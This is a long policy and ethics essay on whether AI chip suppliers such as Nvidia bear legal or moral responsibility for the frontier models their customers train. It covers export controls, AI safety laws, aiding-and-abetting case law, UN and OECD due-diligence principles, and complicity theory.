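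Ten megawatts is a fairly high threshold. If an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts supports roughly 7,000 of them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 similar chips, which would have needed about 3 megawatts. Power use alone wouldn't trigger the extra scrutiny for a cluster of that size.

### The May 2025 statement on training

BIS published a second document that day, on chips used to train AI models. It concerns companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

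In the statement, BIS (2025) names three activities that may need a licence. The first is sending advanced chips to a cloud company, or anyone else, knowing that the recipient will use them to train models for a company from one of the listed countries. The second is transferring chips that are already abroad to someone who will use them for the same purpose. The third is any support or service by an American that may assist such training. An Nvidia engineer who helped a Malaysian neocloud speed up a Chinese client's training run could therefore need a licence, even if no chips changed hands.

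All three apply only if the company also knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer in Johor would not meet that test. A general-purpose model might help with both shopping and weapons questions, and a chip seller will rarely have evidence that the military use is highly probable. Under the statement, a seller should therefore act if it learns that a customer is training a model for these purposes, but it has only a weak reason to investigate.

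The threat to foreign cloud companies is stronger. BIS may put a company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for training models that could support these uses, even if the company broke no rule. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* treats the statement as a warning mainly to foreign data centres that Chinese clients might use.

BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the statement. It interprets controls on weapons and military intelligence that are separate from the AI diffusion rule, so the repeal of that rule in November 2026 didn't remove the statement's legal basis. The statement still matters for training jobs too small for the newer rule to cover.

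A year later, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. Exporters had asked because officials weren't enforcing the diffusion rule, but the licence requirement dated from November 2023. The location of a buyer's ultimate parent therefore matters as much as the buyer's own. Ownership is one of the first things a seller has to establish about a neocloud like Megaspeed, which came out of a Chinese company.

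### The rule of November 2026

Until last month, the biggest gap in the law was for rented chips. A Chinese laboratory that couldn't buy an H100 could usually rent one in Malaysia. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

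The government narrowed that gap with an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS (2026) announced that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. It took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will give "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to a company from a listed country. This applies to data centres "wherever located", so it would cover one in Norway that gives such access to a Chinese tenant. Johnson's news report instead describes the restriction as one on data centres in the embargoed countries.

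"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it has about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 330 of the faster B200s.

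A cluster of 760 H100s is tiny by the standards of frontier training. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, it would take about ten years to do 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute threshold in California's safety law. But in about four months it could do the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek's V3. A tenant could therefore stay just under the limit and still train a respectable model, though one well behind today's best.

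Splitting the work between buildings won't necessarily avoid the rule, because it adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as a unified whole. Building the chips into a foreign product won't avoid it either. Export law normally exempts foreign goods with only a small share of controlled American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption isn't available here.

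The duty can also pass to companies further down the supply chain. A seller's obligation depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. If a data centre starts serving a Chinese laboratory a year later, the data centre's owner or operator has to get the licence. This provision doesn't require the original seller to keep monitoring the data centre, but the seller would have to consider what it has learned before filling the next order.

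Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening to cut off their supply of new chips. Nvidia has the same leverage over a neocloud that refuses to run Fleet Intelligence.

BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat. Alibaba and ByteDance would clearly benefit. The exemption makes the rule harder to apply because the same GPUs could rank videos at one time and train a language model at another. Anyone relying on the exemption therefore needs some idea of what the tenant is running.

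A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller files certain reports. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Johor without the licence that a Malaysian company there would need.

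The rule also formally repeals the diffusion rule, which singled out some models by their training compute and which the government never enforced. The replacement singles out customers by nationality instead.

### What a seller has to find out

Under the new rule, a seller of AI chips must now investigate its customers even if no red flag has appeared. BIS wrote that data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", which includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control from a listed country.

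| Sale | Licence needed? | What the seller has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| To a company from a listed country, or its subsidiary, anywhere abroad | Yes | Who ultimately owns the buyer |
| To a foreign data centre serving such companies above the threshold | Yes, if the seller knows, except for recommender systems | Who the tenants are, who owns them, and how much compute they will get |
| To one of the five added countries | Yes, unless the user is American-owned and the seller reports the sale | Where the user's ultimate parent is |
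| To anyone abroad who will train a model for a listed country's weapons or military intelligence | Yes, if the seller knows | Whether there are signs of such a use |
| To an American laboratory's data centre in Texas | No | Whether there are signs that the chips will leave the country |

Chipmakers have trouble finding out who rents their chips. Nvidia may sell to a server maker, which sells to a neocloud, which leases half its machines to another cloud company, which rents them to a laboratory in Hangzhou. "Indirect access" covers that whole chain. Nvidia can't identify the final user unless the companies in between disclose their customers, so in practice the seller has to get that information by contract.

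BIS has already used licence conditions in this way. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), makes approval depend on the Chinese recipient having "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep out unauthorised remote users. It also limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped for use in the United States. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which the administration uses individual deals to impose many of the customer checks that the diffusion rule would have applied generally. The government now makes suppliers ask customers to screen their own customers, so it is evidently possible for a supplier to ask this.

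These checks still concern who the buyer is far more than what the buyer does. BIS justifies the November rule on the grounds that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and Nvidia's own safety framework lists both hazards for frontier models. But a licence application from a Chinese laboratory doesn't depend on whether its model has safeguards, and an American laboratory in the same building doesn't need to apply.

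The licence requirement also seems to leave a gap in the United States. It applies to chips sent abroad, so a Chinese company that rents GPUs in Virginia appears to fall outside it. Wiley's alert notes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud access without overturning it.

### AI safety laws bind developers

The safety rules that legislators have written for AI training apply to the companies that do the training. California's Senate Bill 53 covers developers' own models but not the chips used to train them. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, binds large developers of frontier models rather than their suppliers.

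Both states rely on developers to recognise when they have crossed the threshold. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, would take about 29,000 H100s working for 100 days. The companies that sold or rented out those chips would probably suspect that a run of roughly that size was happening, but neither law requires them to tell anyone. Requiring suppliers to report very large customers would give regulators a second source of information.

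The EU's AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models on their "providers", the companies that develop them or put them on the market under their own name. Providers must document how much compute they used, so a regulator can learn this from the developer but not from the chip seller. The act comes closest to regulating suppliers in its rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for such a system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and help it will give. A lawyer could argue that rented compute is one of these services, but the supplier's duty would be to help the provider comply, and the rule doesn't apply to training a general-purpose model as such.

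Three proposals in Congress would go further than the state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. These duties would apply to a chipmaker for the models it builds, not for the chips it sells, though Nvidia could lose a sale if the government blocked a model.

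### The customer checks California almost adopted

California came close to regulating suppliers in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed that August, would have put duties on operators of large "computing clusters" as well as on developers. It defined a cluster as a set of machines that are joined by very fast links, can do at least 10²⁰ operations per second, and can be used to train AI. That is about 50,000 H100s at their peak 8-bit speed, or 100,000 at 16 bits. At 40% of that peak, such a cluster would take about a month to do 10²⁶ operations, the bill's main compute threshold for a model.

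Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, an operator would have had to collect the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have had to check again each time for a repeat customer, keep records of who used the machines, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

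Unlike the export rules, these checks would have applied to an American customer in California as well as a foreign one, and they would have depended on the model a customer meant to train rather than the country its owners came from. They wouldn't have required the operator to judge whether the training was safe. But an operator that knew a customer was training a covered model would also have known that the customer had safety duties under the same bill, and it would have been able to stop the job.

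The bill would have placed the duty on the company running the machines. Nvidia would have been bound only for clusters it operated itself, not for selling 100,000 GPUs to a cloud company. That choice is defensible because an operator can watch a job and stop it, while a chip seller can do neither after delivery.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, rather than to the checks cloud companies would have to run on their customers. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, left those checks out of Senate Bill 53, which he wrote the following year.

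President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make companies report any cluster above the same 10²⁰ threshold, including its location. This requirement applied to whoever acquired or owned the cluster, not to the company that sold the chips. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### Could a victim sue the chipmaker?

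A court can hold a company liable for helping someone else do wrong, known as aiding and abetting. The Supreme Court explained how much help makes a company liable in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and hadn't done enough to remove the group.

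The justices ruled unanimously for the companies. They held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else and had no particular connection to the attack. Courts consider help and knowledge together, so the more help a defendant gave, the less proof of intent they may require. But general awareness that some users are criminals is not enough, or phone companies would be liable for crimes that people plan by phone.

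*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) is closer to the chip trade because it concerned a physical product and a chain of resellers. Mexico argued that American gunmakers kept selling through the same channels even though they knew some dealers were supplying traffickers. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. The gunmakers mostly sold to wholesalers, who then sold to dealers, and Mexico hadn't identified particular illegal sales that the gunmakers had assisted. Their failure to impose stricter rules on dealers didn't amount to taking part in the dealers' crimes.

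The argument applies fairly well to chips, with neoclouds in place of the dealers. A chipmaker that sells on standard terms through server makers, and merely suspects that some buyers are smugglers, seems to be in much the same position as the gunmakers. Unfortunately, this discourages companies from learning about their customers, because a future plaintiff could use what they learn as evidence against them. Export law counters that incentive by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but only for the uses and customers it controls.

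The protection has a limit. In both cases the Court distinguished *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), which upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that kept selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully prescribe. The quantity itself was evidence against the seller, which had also encouraged the orders. A chipmaker that kept selling thousands of GPUs to one suspicious buyer, after seeing clear signs of where they were going, would be in a worse legal position than one that sold to a whole industry.

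A company takes on even more legal risk when it tailors a product to a customer's wrongdoing. In *Cisco v. Doe*, members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, accuse the network equipment maker Cisco of designing parts of a surveillance system that Chinese police used to find and torture them. A federal appeals court revived the suit in 2023, and in January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether the laws it relies on allow aiding-and-abetting claims. Those laws concern torture and other grave violations of international law, so even on the broadest reading they would help victims of a surveillance state more than someone harmed by a badly trained model.

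Another group of plaintiffs has tried ordinary negligence. In December 2025 Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser in Texas over chips found in Russian missiles and drones. They allege that the companies ignored years of warnings that intermediaries were diverting their products. Negligence depends on whether a company was reasonably careful, so the plaintiffs don't have to show that it meant to help Russia, but they must show that it owed a duty to people in Ukraine and that its carelessness caused their injuries, even though resellers and an army stood between them. This case is probably the closest analogy to a suit over diverted GPUs.

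A claim over frontier training would face another obstacle, because training a powerful model is legal, whereas the missiles involved an obvious wrong. A chip that computes correctly also isn't defective, and American product law generally holds the maker of a sound component liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product's design, and that involvement made the product defective. Nvidia's engineers do help some laboratories get the most out of its machines, but making a training run faster is very different from designing the model's behaviour.

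No lawsuit over the dangers of frontier AI appears to name a company for supplying the chips. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a California court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Google designs AI chips, but it is a defendant because it develops models. Authors have sued Nvidia, but for training its own models on their books.

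### A lawful customer in Texas

Suppose an American laboratory orders 100,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs for a data centre in Texas, where it plans to train a model more capable than any in existence. Nvidia doesn't need an export licence, though it would have to act on signs that someone meant to ship the chips abroad. Nvidia also doesn't have to ask what the laboratory will train or whether the laboratory has a safety framework. If the laboratory is big enough for California's law to apply, it must publish and follow a framework, but Nvidia may sell it the chips even if it doesn't.

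If someone later used the finished model to help attack a power grid, the victims would have a hard time winning a lawsuit against Nvidia. They would probably have to show either that Nvidia knowingly took part in the wrongdoing or that it owed them a duty of care, which no court has yet recognised for a chip seller.

If the laboratory put the same machines in Malaysia, Nvidia would have to report the sale but still wouldn't need a licence. A Chinese start-up that wanted 800 H100s in the same building to train a harmless translation model would need a licence.

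Nvidia could still ask the American laboratory about safety, since American law generally lets a company choose its customers, but it would have to be careful how it used the answers. The Justice Department has opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia, according to Johnson, and a dominant supplier that turns away some laboratories while investing in their competitors invites suspicion. Published conditions that applied equally to every large customer would be easier to defend than private refusals. An agreement among chipmakers to refuse the same customers would be riskier than a policy Nvidia adopted alone.

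## Is a supplier responsible for what its customers train?

American law lets Nvidia sell 100,000 GPUs to a laboratory in Texas without asking how the laboratory will keep its models safe. Nvidia might still have a moral duty to ask. That depends mostly on how much its chips contribute to a dangerous model, what it knows about the buyer, and what it could reasonably do about the risk.

### The argument for responsibility

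Someone who thinks Nvidia shares responsibility could argue as follows:

1. Frontier training needs an enormous number of accelerators. Nvidia supplies most of them, and a laboratory can't easily replace it.
2. Nvidia knows who its few largest end users are and that they intend to train frontier models.
3. Nvidia can influence those customers at little cost to itself.
4. Nvidia earns a great deal from the sales.
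5. A company that knowingly makes a large and profitable contribution to a dangerous activity should take cheap steps to make it safer.

Therefore, Nvidia should take such steps with the customers that train frontier models. Doing so wouldn't make Nvidia responsible for everything a model does, or require it to turn away its best customers.

The first premise holds for the market as a whole, but how well it holds varies by laboratory. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a partnership to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI. At about two kilowatts per Blackwell GPU, including cooling, that is about five million GPUs, or roughly three years of Google's chip output at its late-2025 rate. OpenAI couldn't have placed that order anywhere else. Google trains Gemini on its own accelerators, so Nvidia contributes little to it.

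The argument that Nvidia is partly responsible for what its customers train depends only partly on how large and hard to replace its contribution is. Nvidia also designs its machines for AI and plans deployments with the laboratories that will use them. A critic could say that size and difficulty of replacement would also make a power company responsible, though nobody expects one to read a laboratory's safety policy. The same reasoning would apply even more to TSMC, which is harder to replace than Nvidia because it makes Nvidia's chips. But a power company sells the same electricity to a bakery, and TSMC doesn't normally choose which laboratory gets a chip.

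Nvidia also knows which laboratories these are, even when a cloud company is the direct customer. In its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), it told investors that Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI, Reflection, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI were all "scaling compute aggressively". Nvidia can't know what an unfinished model will be able to do, but it can read any safety framework the laboratory has published, which is enough to support a weaker version of the second premise.

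A chipmaker can influence its customers at little expense only up to a point. Nvidia (2026) reported net income of $59.7 billion for the quarter that ended in July, or about $27 million an hour. Employing fifty specialists to read frameworks and question laboratories might cost $20 million a year, about 45 minutes' profit. Refusing a sale would be riskier, because Nvidia depends heavily on a few customers and a serious quarrel with any of them would hurt it. The third premise holds for questions and ordinary contract terms, but weakens as the demands grow.

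Profiting from a sale adds less to a supplier's responsibility than people tend to think. A grocer who sells food to a burglar profits from the sale but isn't responsible for the burglary. Nvidia's profits matter mainly because they show that it can afford low-cost safety steps.

The moral principle in the fifth premise remains, and it applies only if frontier training is dangerous. Many people doubt that it is, but Nvidia can't easily agree with them, because its own framework lists cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction among the hazards of frontier models.

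### Nvidia's stakes in its customers

Nvidia also invests in the laboratories that use its chips. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reports that it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which would buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft and work with Nvidia on future chips and model engineering. Nvidia's September partnership with OpenAI included a plan to invest up to $100 billion in the company. Both investment figures are upper limits, so they don't show what Nvidia has paid. Fortune also lists Nvidia investments of $6.6 billion in OpenAI and $6 billion in xAI, but those sums match whole funding rounds, and Nvidia's share was probably much smaller.

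The company's accounts are a better guide to its total spending. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, and it told shareholders that these included AI model makers that buy its products directly or through cloud companies. Its non-marketable securities, which include its stakes in private companies, rose from $22.3 billion at the end of January to $43.4 billion at the end of April (Nvidia, 2026). Its holdings of listed shares rose from $12.9 billion in January to $42.8 billion by late July. These totals cover many companies besides AI laboratories, and rising share prices may explain part of the increase in the listed holdings.

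A neutral seller can say that it treats all buyers alike and gains nothing from what they do with the goods. Nvidia can't claim to gain nothing from Anthropic's work, because it owns a stake in the company that gains value when Anthropic's models succeed. An investor can also ask for information that an ordinary supplier would struggle to get.

The UN's human rights office has taken a similar view of financial institutions. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Human Rights Office confirms banks have human rights responsibilities*, the office confirmed that buying and holding a company's shares creates a "business relationship" with that company. It is hard to see why Nvidia, which invests its own money in its customers, should have less responsibility than a bank that holds shares for a client.

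Still, a minority shareholder doesn't run the laboratory, and wanting a model to sell well is very different from wanting it to do harm. The investments give Nvidia more knowledge and influence, and it can no longer claim to be indifferent, but they don't make it the model's developer. Nvidia can still claim to be less involved with a laboratory it only supplies.

### How Nvidia divides responsibility

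Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave the company's view to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. According to Finkle's *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*, Dally suggested that ensuring exceptionally large new models are accurate and safe is "a natural role for regulators". Finkle also writes that developers set a model's limits during training. Nvidia offers them free software, NeMo Guardrails, to help keep a model's answers accurate and appropriate. On the day of the hearing, Nvidia also joined the White House's voluntary AI commitments, which included testing products before release.

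Three years later, Huang told the Senate that the government sets policy and "NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully". He described a team that checks sales for red flags, but he was talking about where chips go. His written statement mentions AI safety once, to say that open models can help researchers examine and improve it. He doesn't discuss the danger of a model that an American laboratory trains lawfully. The hearing was about smuggling and China, so this omission is weak evidence of what he thinks. He also admitted that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

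This division of labour would be reasonable if regulators did their part. But so far American lawmakers have mostly just required developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Until that changes, Nvidia has to do very little to comply fully when it sells to an American laboratory.

Nvidia has also fought some of the rules that did cover its customers, such as the AI diffusion rule. It objected mainly to the limits on chip sales, so its opposition doesn't contradict Dally. But a company that says the government is responsible for safety has some obligation not to make that responsibility harder to carry out.

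### The arguments against

The simplest argument for Nvidia is that accelerators have many uses, most of them harmless, and that the seller of a general-purpose product isn't responsible for one buyer's misuse. This is a good argument for most sales, because frontier laboratories use only a minority of the world's accelerators. It is much weaker when a buyer has announced that it will train the most capable model in the world, because Nvidia then has no reason to expect the buyer to use the chips for something else, such as weather forecasting.

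Nvidia's defenders can also argue that it isn't responsible for what customers train, because it can't see what they're training. Hardware companies do have this problem. BSR's *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels* acknowledges that vendors who sell through partners often don't fully know who ends up with their products, and concludes that vendors need those partners to check for harmful uses too. BSR advises companies on sustainability, and the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise paid for the paper. Nvidia is still at fault if it fails to read a public document, but not if it misses something no reasonable check would have found, such as the hidden abilities of a half-trained model.

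The developer makes the decisive choices, including the data, the tests and the release date. Those choices are a good reason to blame Nvidia much less than the developer, but they don't show that Nvidia has no responsibility, because more than one party can be responsible for the same harm. When a drunk driver kills someone, the barman who kept serving him and watched him pick up his keys is also partly to blame, and this doesn't make the driver any less guilty.

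The best objection is that Nvidia has no public mandate to decide which laboratories are safe enough to have chips. If it made those decisions, one company would control who may build advanced AI while owning stakes in some of the competitors. Nvidia also has no special skill in judging other companies' safety work, and its own safety framework is less detailed than most.

This rules out asking Nvidia to judge whether a particular model is too dangerous to train, but Nvidia could still have a duty to check whether a customer has met standards set by others. A bank asks a borrower for audited accounts without doing the audit itself. Nvidia could similarly ask whether a laboratory has published the framework it promised in Seoul, whether an outside body has reviewed it, and whether the laboratory is following it.

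### What the UN and OECD expect of suppliers

Governments and companies have argued about suppliers' responsibilities for decades. Their main reference is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in June 2011. Shift's *About This Interactive Version* explains that the principles create no new obligations in international law. But the responsibility they describe exists "over and above compliance with national laws", according to the text in Shift's *Pillar 2*, so Huang's promise to comply fully would not be enough to meet that responsibility. The principles apply to at least some of the worst AI risks, since a cyberattack that shut down hospitals would violate patients' rights to life and health.

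They describe three ways in which a company can be involved in a harm:

- It causes the harm if its own actions are enough to bring it about.
- It contributes if it acts alongside others to produce the harm, or helps or encourages someone else to do it.
- It is directly linked if it did neither, but a business relationship connects its products, services or operations to the harm.

A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help repair the damage. One that is only directly linked to the harm doesn't have to provide a remedy, but it should use whatever leverage it has to change the behaviour of whoever is doing the harm. If it has too little leverage, it should try to get more, perhaps by working with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the business relationship, after weighing any harm that ending it would do.

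In advice about banks, OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, explained the difference between contributing to harm and being linked to it. Suppose a bank finances a project that clearly risks driving people from their homes. If the bank "knew or should have known" of the risk and did nothing to make its client address it, the bank may have contributed to any evictions that follow. If it took reasonable steps and the client evicted people anyway, the bank is in principle only linked to the harm. OHCHR bases the distinction on the bank's own conduct so that careful banks are not held as responsible as careless ones.

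Later documents apply these ideas to technology. OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) says that a technology company can contribute to harm that a third party does with its product. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also has guidelines for multinational companies. The latest version extends checks to the buyers and users of a company's products and covers foreseeable misuse, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence*.

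The OECD then released AI-specific guidance at a summit in India in 2026, according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). The guidance lists "semiconductor manufacturers and distributors" among the suppliers of AI inputs, along with cloud companies and investors. The OECD expects all of them to carry out due diligence, though the guidance is voluntary and separate from legal liability.

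A chipmaker following this guidance would find out which of its customers develop AI systems and roughly what kinds. If a customer looked high-risk, the chipmaker would ask which safety standards it had adopted, what dangers it had found and what it was doing about them. The OECD also suggests writing expectations into contracts, linking future orders to a customer's conduct and, after a sale, restricting services such as support and updates. It regards ending a relationship as a last resort.

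A chipmaker would learn from the guidance how to question a laboratory about frontier training, but not which answers should worry it. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a response from OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, criticises the text for failing to identify AI's many human and environmental risks. The OECD does cite assistance with weapons development as an example of a high-risk use, but it deliberately avoids a fixed list.

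### A laboratory with weak safeguards

Suppose a laboratory publishes a safety framework that includes no tests for cyberattack capabilities and no conditions for halting development. It trains a frontier model on 100,000 Nvidia GPUs and releases it. Criminals use the model to shut down a group of hospitals, and patients die.

The criminals caused the deaths, and the laboratory contributed by releasing the model without adequate safeguards. Nvidia didn't cause the deaths, because a GPU does nothing until someone runs a program on it. But the model was trained on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia is at least directly linked to the harm, even if the laboratory used the chips through a cloud company. Whether Nvidia also contributed depends on what it knew and did.

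| What Nvidia knew | What Nvidia did | Nvidia's relation to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| It sold to a cloud company and couldn't have found out about the laboratory | Made reasonable checks | Directly linked |
| It knew the laboratory but never read the framework | Nothing | Arguably contributed |
| It read the framework and saw the gaps | Pressed the laboratory to fix them and put terms in the contract | Directly linked |
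| It saw test results showing that the model could carry out such attacks | Shipped more GPUs and sent engineers to help | Contributed |

The second row is the hardest. The OECD gives an example that helps Nvidia. A company sells worker-monitoring software to an employer with a bad record, which uses it to identify and dismiss union organisers. The seller contributed to the harm because the software's intended use was likely to do harm, it had too few safeguards, and the buyer's record was a warning. If a university buys the same software for research and then secretly monitors its staff, the seller didn't contribute, because neither the stated use nor the buyer gave it reason to expect harm.

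A laboratory with weak safeguards falls somewhere between the employer and the university. Training a model isn't harmful in itself, but the laboratory has published evidence that it isn't looking for a well-known danger. If its framework has no test for cyberattack, Nvidia should have known the customer was risky. But if experts merely disagree about whether the laboratory's tests are strict enough, it would be unfair to expect Nvidia to have known better than they did.

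By this standard, Nvidia does better if it reads the framework and acts on what it learns than if it never reads it. But American liability law can discourage a company from looking.

Nvidia's position can also change after the sale. If it learned of the gaps only a year later, it would start out directly linked. If it then kept supplying parts, software and new chips without raising the problem, OHCHR's reasoning suggests it would eventually become a contributor.

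### "Someone else would have sold it"

Nvidia could reply that if it had refused the order, another supplier would have filled it, the laboratory would have trained the same model, and the same patients would have died. On this argument, Nvidia isn't responsible because its sale made no difference.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, who have examined this kind of excuse in detail, define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits (Lepora and Goodin 2017). The word "potentially" is important. *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin 2013) gives the example of a firing squad whose four bullets strike a prisoner's heart at the same moment. Each marksman can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died even without his shot. If that were a good excuse, it would excuse all four, and nobody would be responsible for the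 death.

They judge each act by what one could reasonably expect beforehand. The other three rifles might have jammed, and then the fourth shot would have caused the death. Each shot was therefore potentially essential, which is enough for complicity.

A chipmaker that sells a laboratory 100,000 accelerators often cannot truthfully say that someone else would have sold them. With chips scarce in 2026, few other companies could deliver that many comparable accelerators, and the laboratory would have to adapt its software to them. The claim is more plausible for an order of 500 GPUs.

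Lepora and Goodin also measure how central a contribution is. They take every way the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and add up the weights of those in which the contribution is necessary. Suppose that before the sale there was a 70% chance that the laboratory would train its model on Nvidia's chips, 20% on Google's and 10% on someone else's. Nvidia's supply is necessary only in the first case, so its centrality is 0.7. For a model that Google trains on its own chips, Nvidia's centrality would be close to zero.

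Other factors affect how much a contribution counts. A sale made months before the harm, with many decisions still to come, counts for less than one made just before it. An irreversible act counts for more, and the sale of a chip without a kill switch is hard to reverse. Helping to make a plan counts for more than following someone else's, so Nvidia's engineering work with a laboratory makes it more responsible than a standard sale would.

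*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the theory, puts the elements of blame into a formula:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

*B* is how bad the wrong is, *C* is the size of the contribution, and *S* is how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *R* is the accomplice's responsibility for its own act. It is zero if the accomplice acted under complete compulsion, or couldn't have known either that it was contributing or that the act it contributed to was wrong.

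As an invented example, let *B* be 0.8 and *C* be 0.3, and let *S* be zero because Nvidia doesn't want anyone to attack hospitals. The blame then varies with *R*, even though the chips and the deaths stay the same. If Nvidia couldn't have known about the laboratory, *R* is zero and so is the blame. If it should have known but didn't, *R* might be 0.5, which makes the blame 0.12. If it knew everything, *R* is 1 and the blame doubles to 0.24.

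Some people would be more reluctant to blame a supplier who doesn't share the customer's aim. *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise' by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin* finds their strict definition of complicity, which requires only causation and knowledge, convincing but "perhaps controversially" drawn. If an accomplice had to share the wrongdoer's aim, Nvidia would not be an accomplice in any row of the table, and American courts lean somewhat towards requiring a shared aim. But a man who sells petrol to a customer who has just threatened to burn down a house is surely to blame, even if he hopes the customer will change his mind.

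A more serious difficulty is that a supplier can be complicit only if someone else did wrong. Suppose the laboratory had taken every precaution that informed people thought necessary, and the disaster happened anyway. Perhaps nobody did wrong, and in that case Nvidia can't be an accomplice. The theory of complicity therefore supports blaming a supplier for helping a reckless laboratory, but it doesn't show that supplying frontier training is wrong in general. People who think all such training is reckless have to argue for that separately.

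### Blame and prevention

All of this concerns blame for past harm. A supplier can also have a duty to reduce future risk, whether or not it is to blame for anything. Someone who smells gas in a neighbour's house should call for help even though he had nothing to do with the leak, because he noticed it and calling is easy.

Under the UN principles, a company that is directly linked to a harm but has not contributed to it should still use its leverage to reduce it. So even if Nvidia showed that it was not complicit in the harm a careless laboratory caused, it would still have reason to ask the laboratory to improve.

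"Someone else would have sold it" is a poor excuse for past conduct, but a supplier deciding what to do next does need to consider whether refusing a sale would reduce the risk. If the laboratory would go to a supplier that asks no questions, refusing might make things worse, which is a reason to choose a different step. That possibility gives Nvidia no reason to avoid asking questions or writing terms into a contract, because a laboratory is unlikely to abandon years of software over a request to see its test results.

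Lepora and Goodin, whose work grew partly out of humanitarian aid, accept that contributing to a wrong can be the lesser evil. An aid group may have to give supplies to a warlord to reach starving people. They think the group should admit that it is contributing to a wrong, even if it is right to go ahead. Nvidia could similarly defend selling to a careless laboratory by arguing that being a supplier gives it some influence it would not otherwise have, but that defence works only if Nvidia uses the influence.

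### Which customers this applies to

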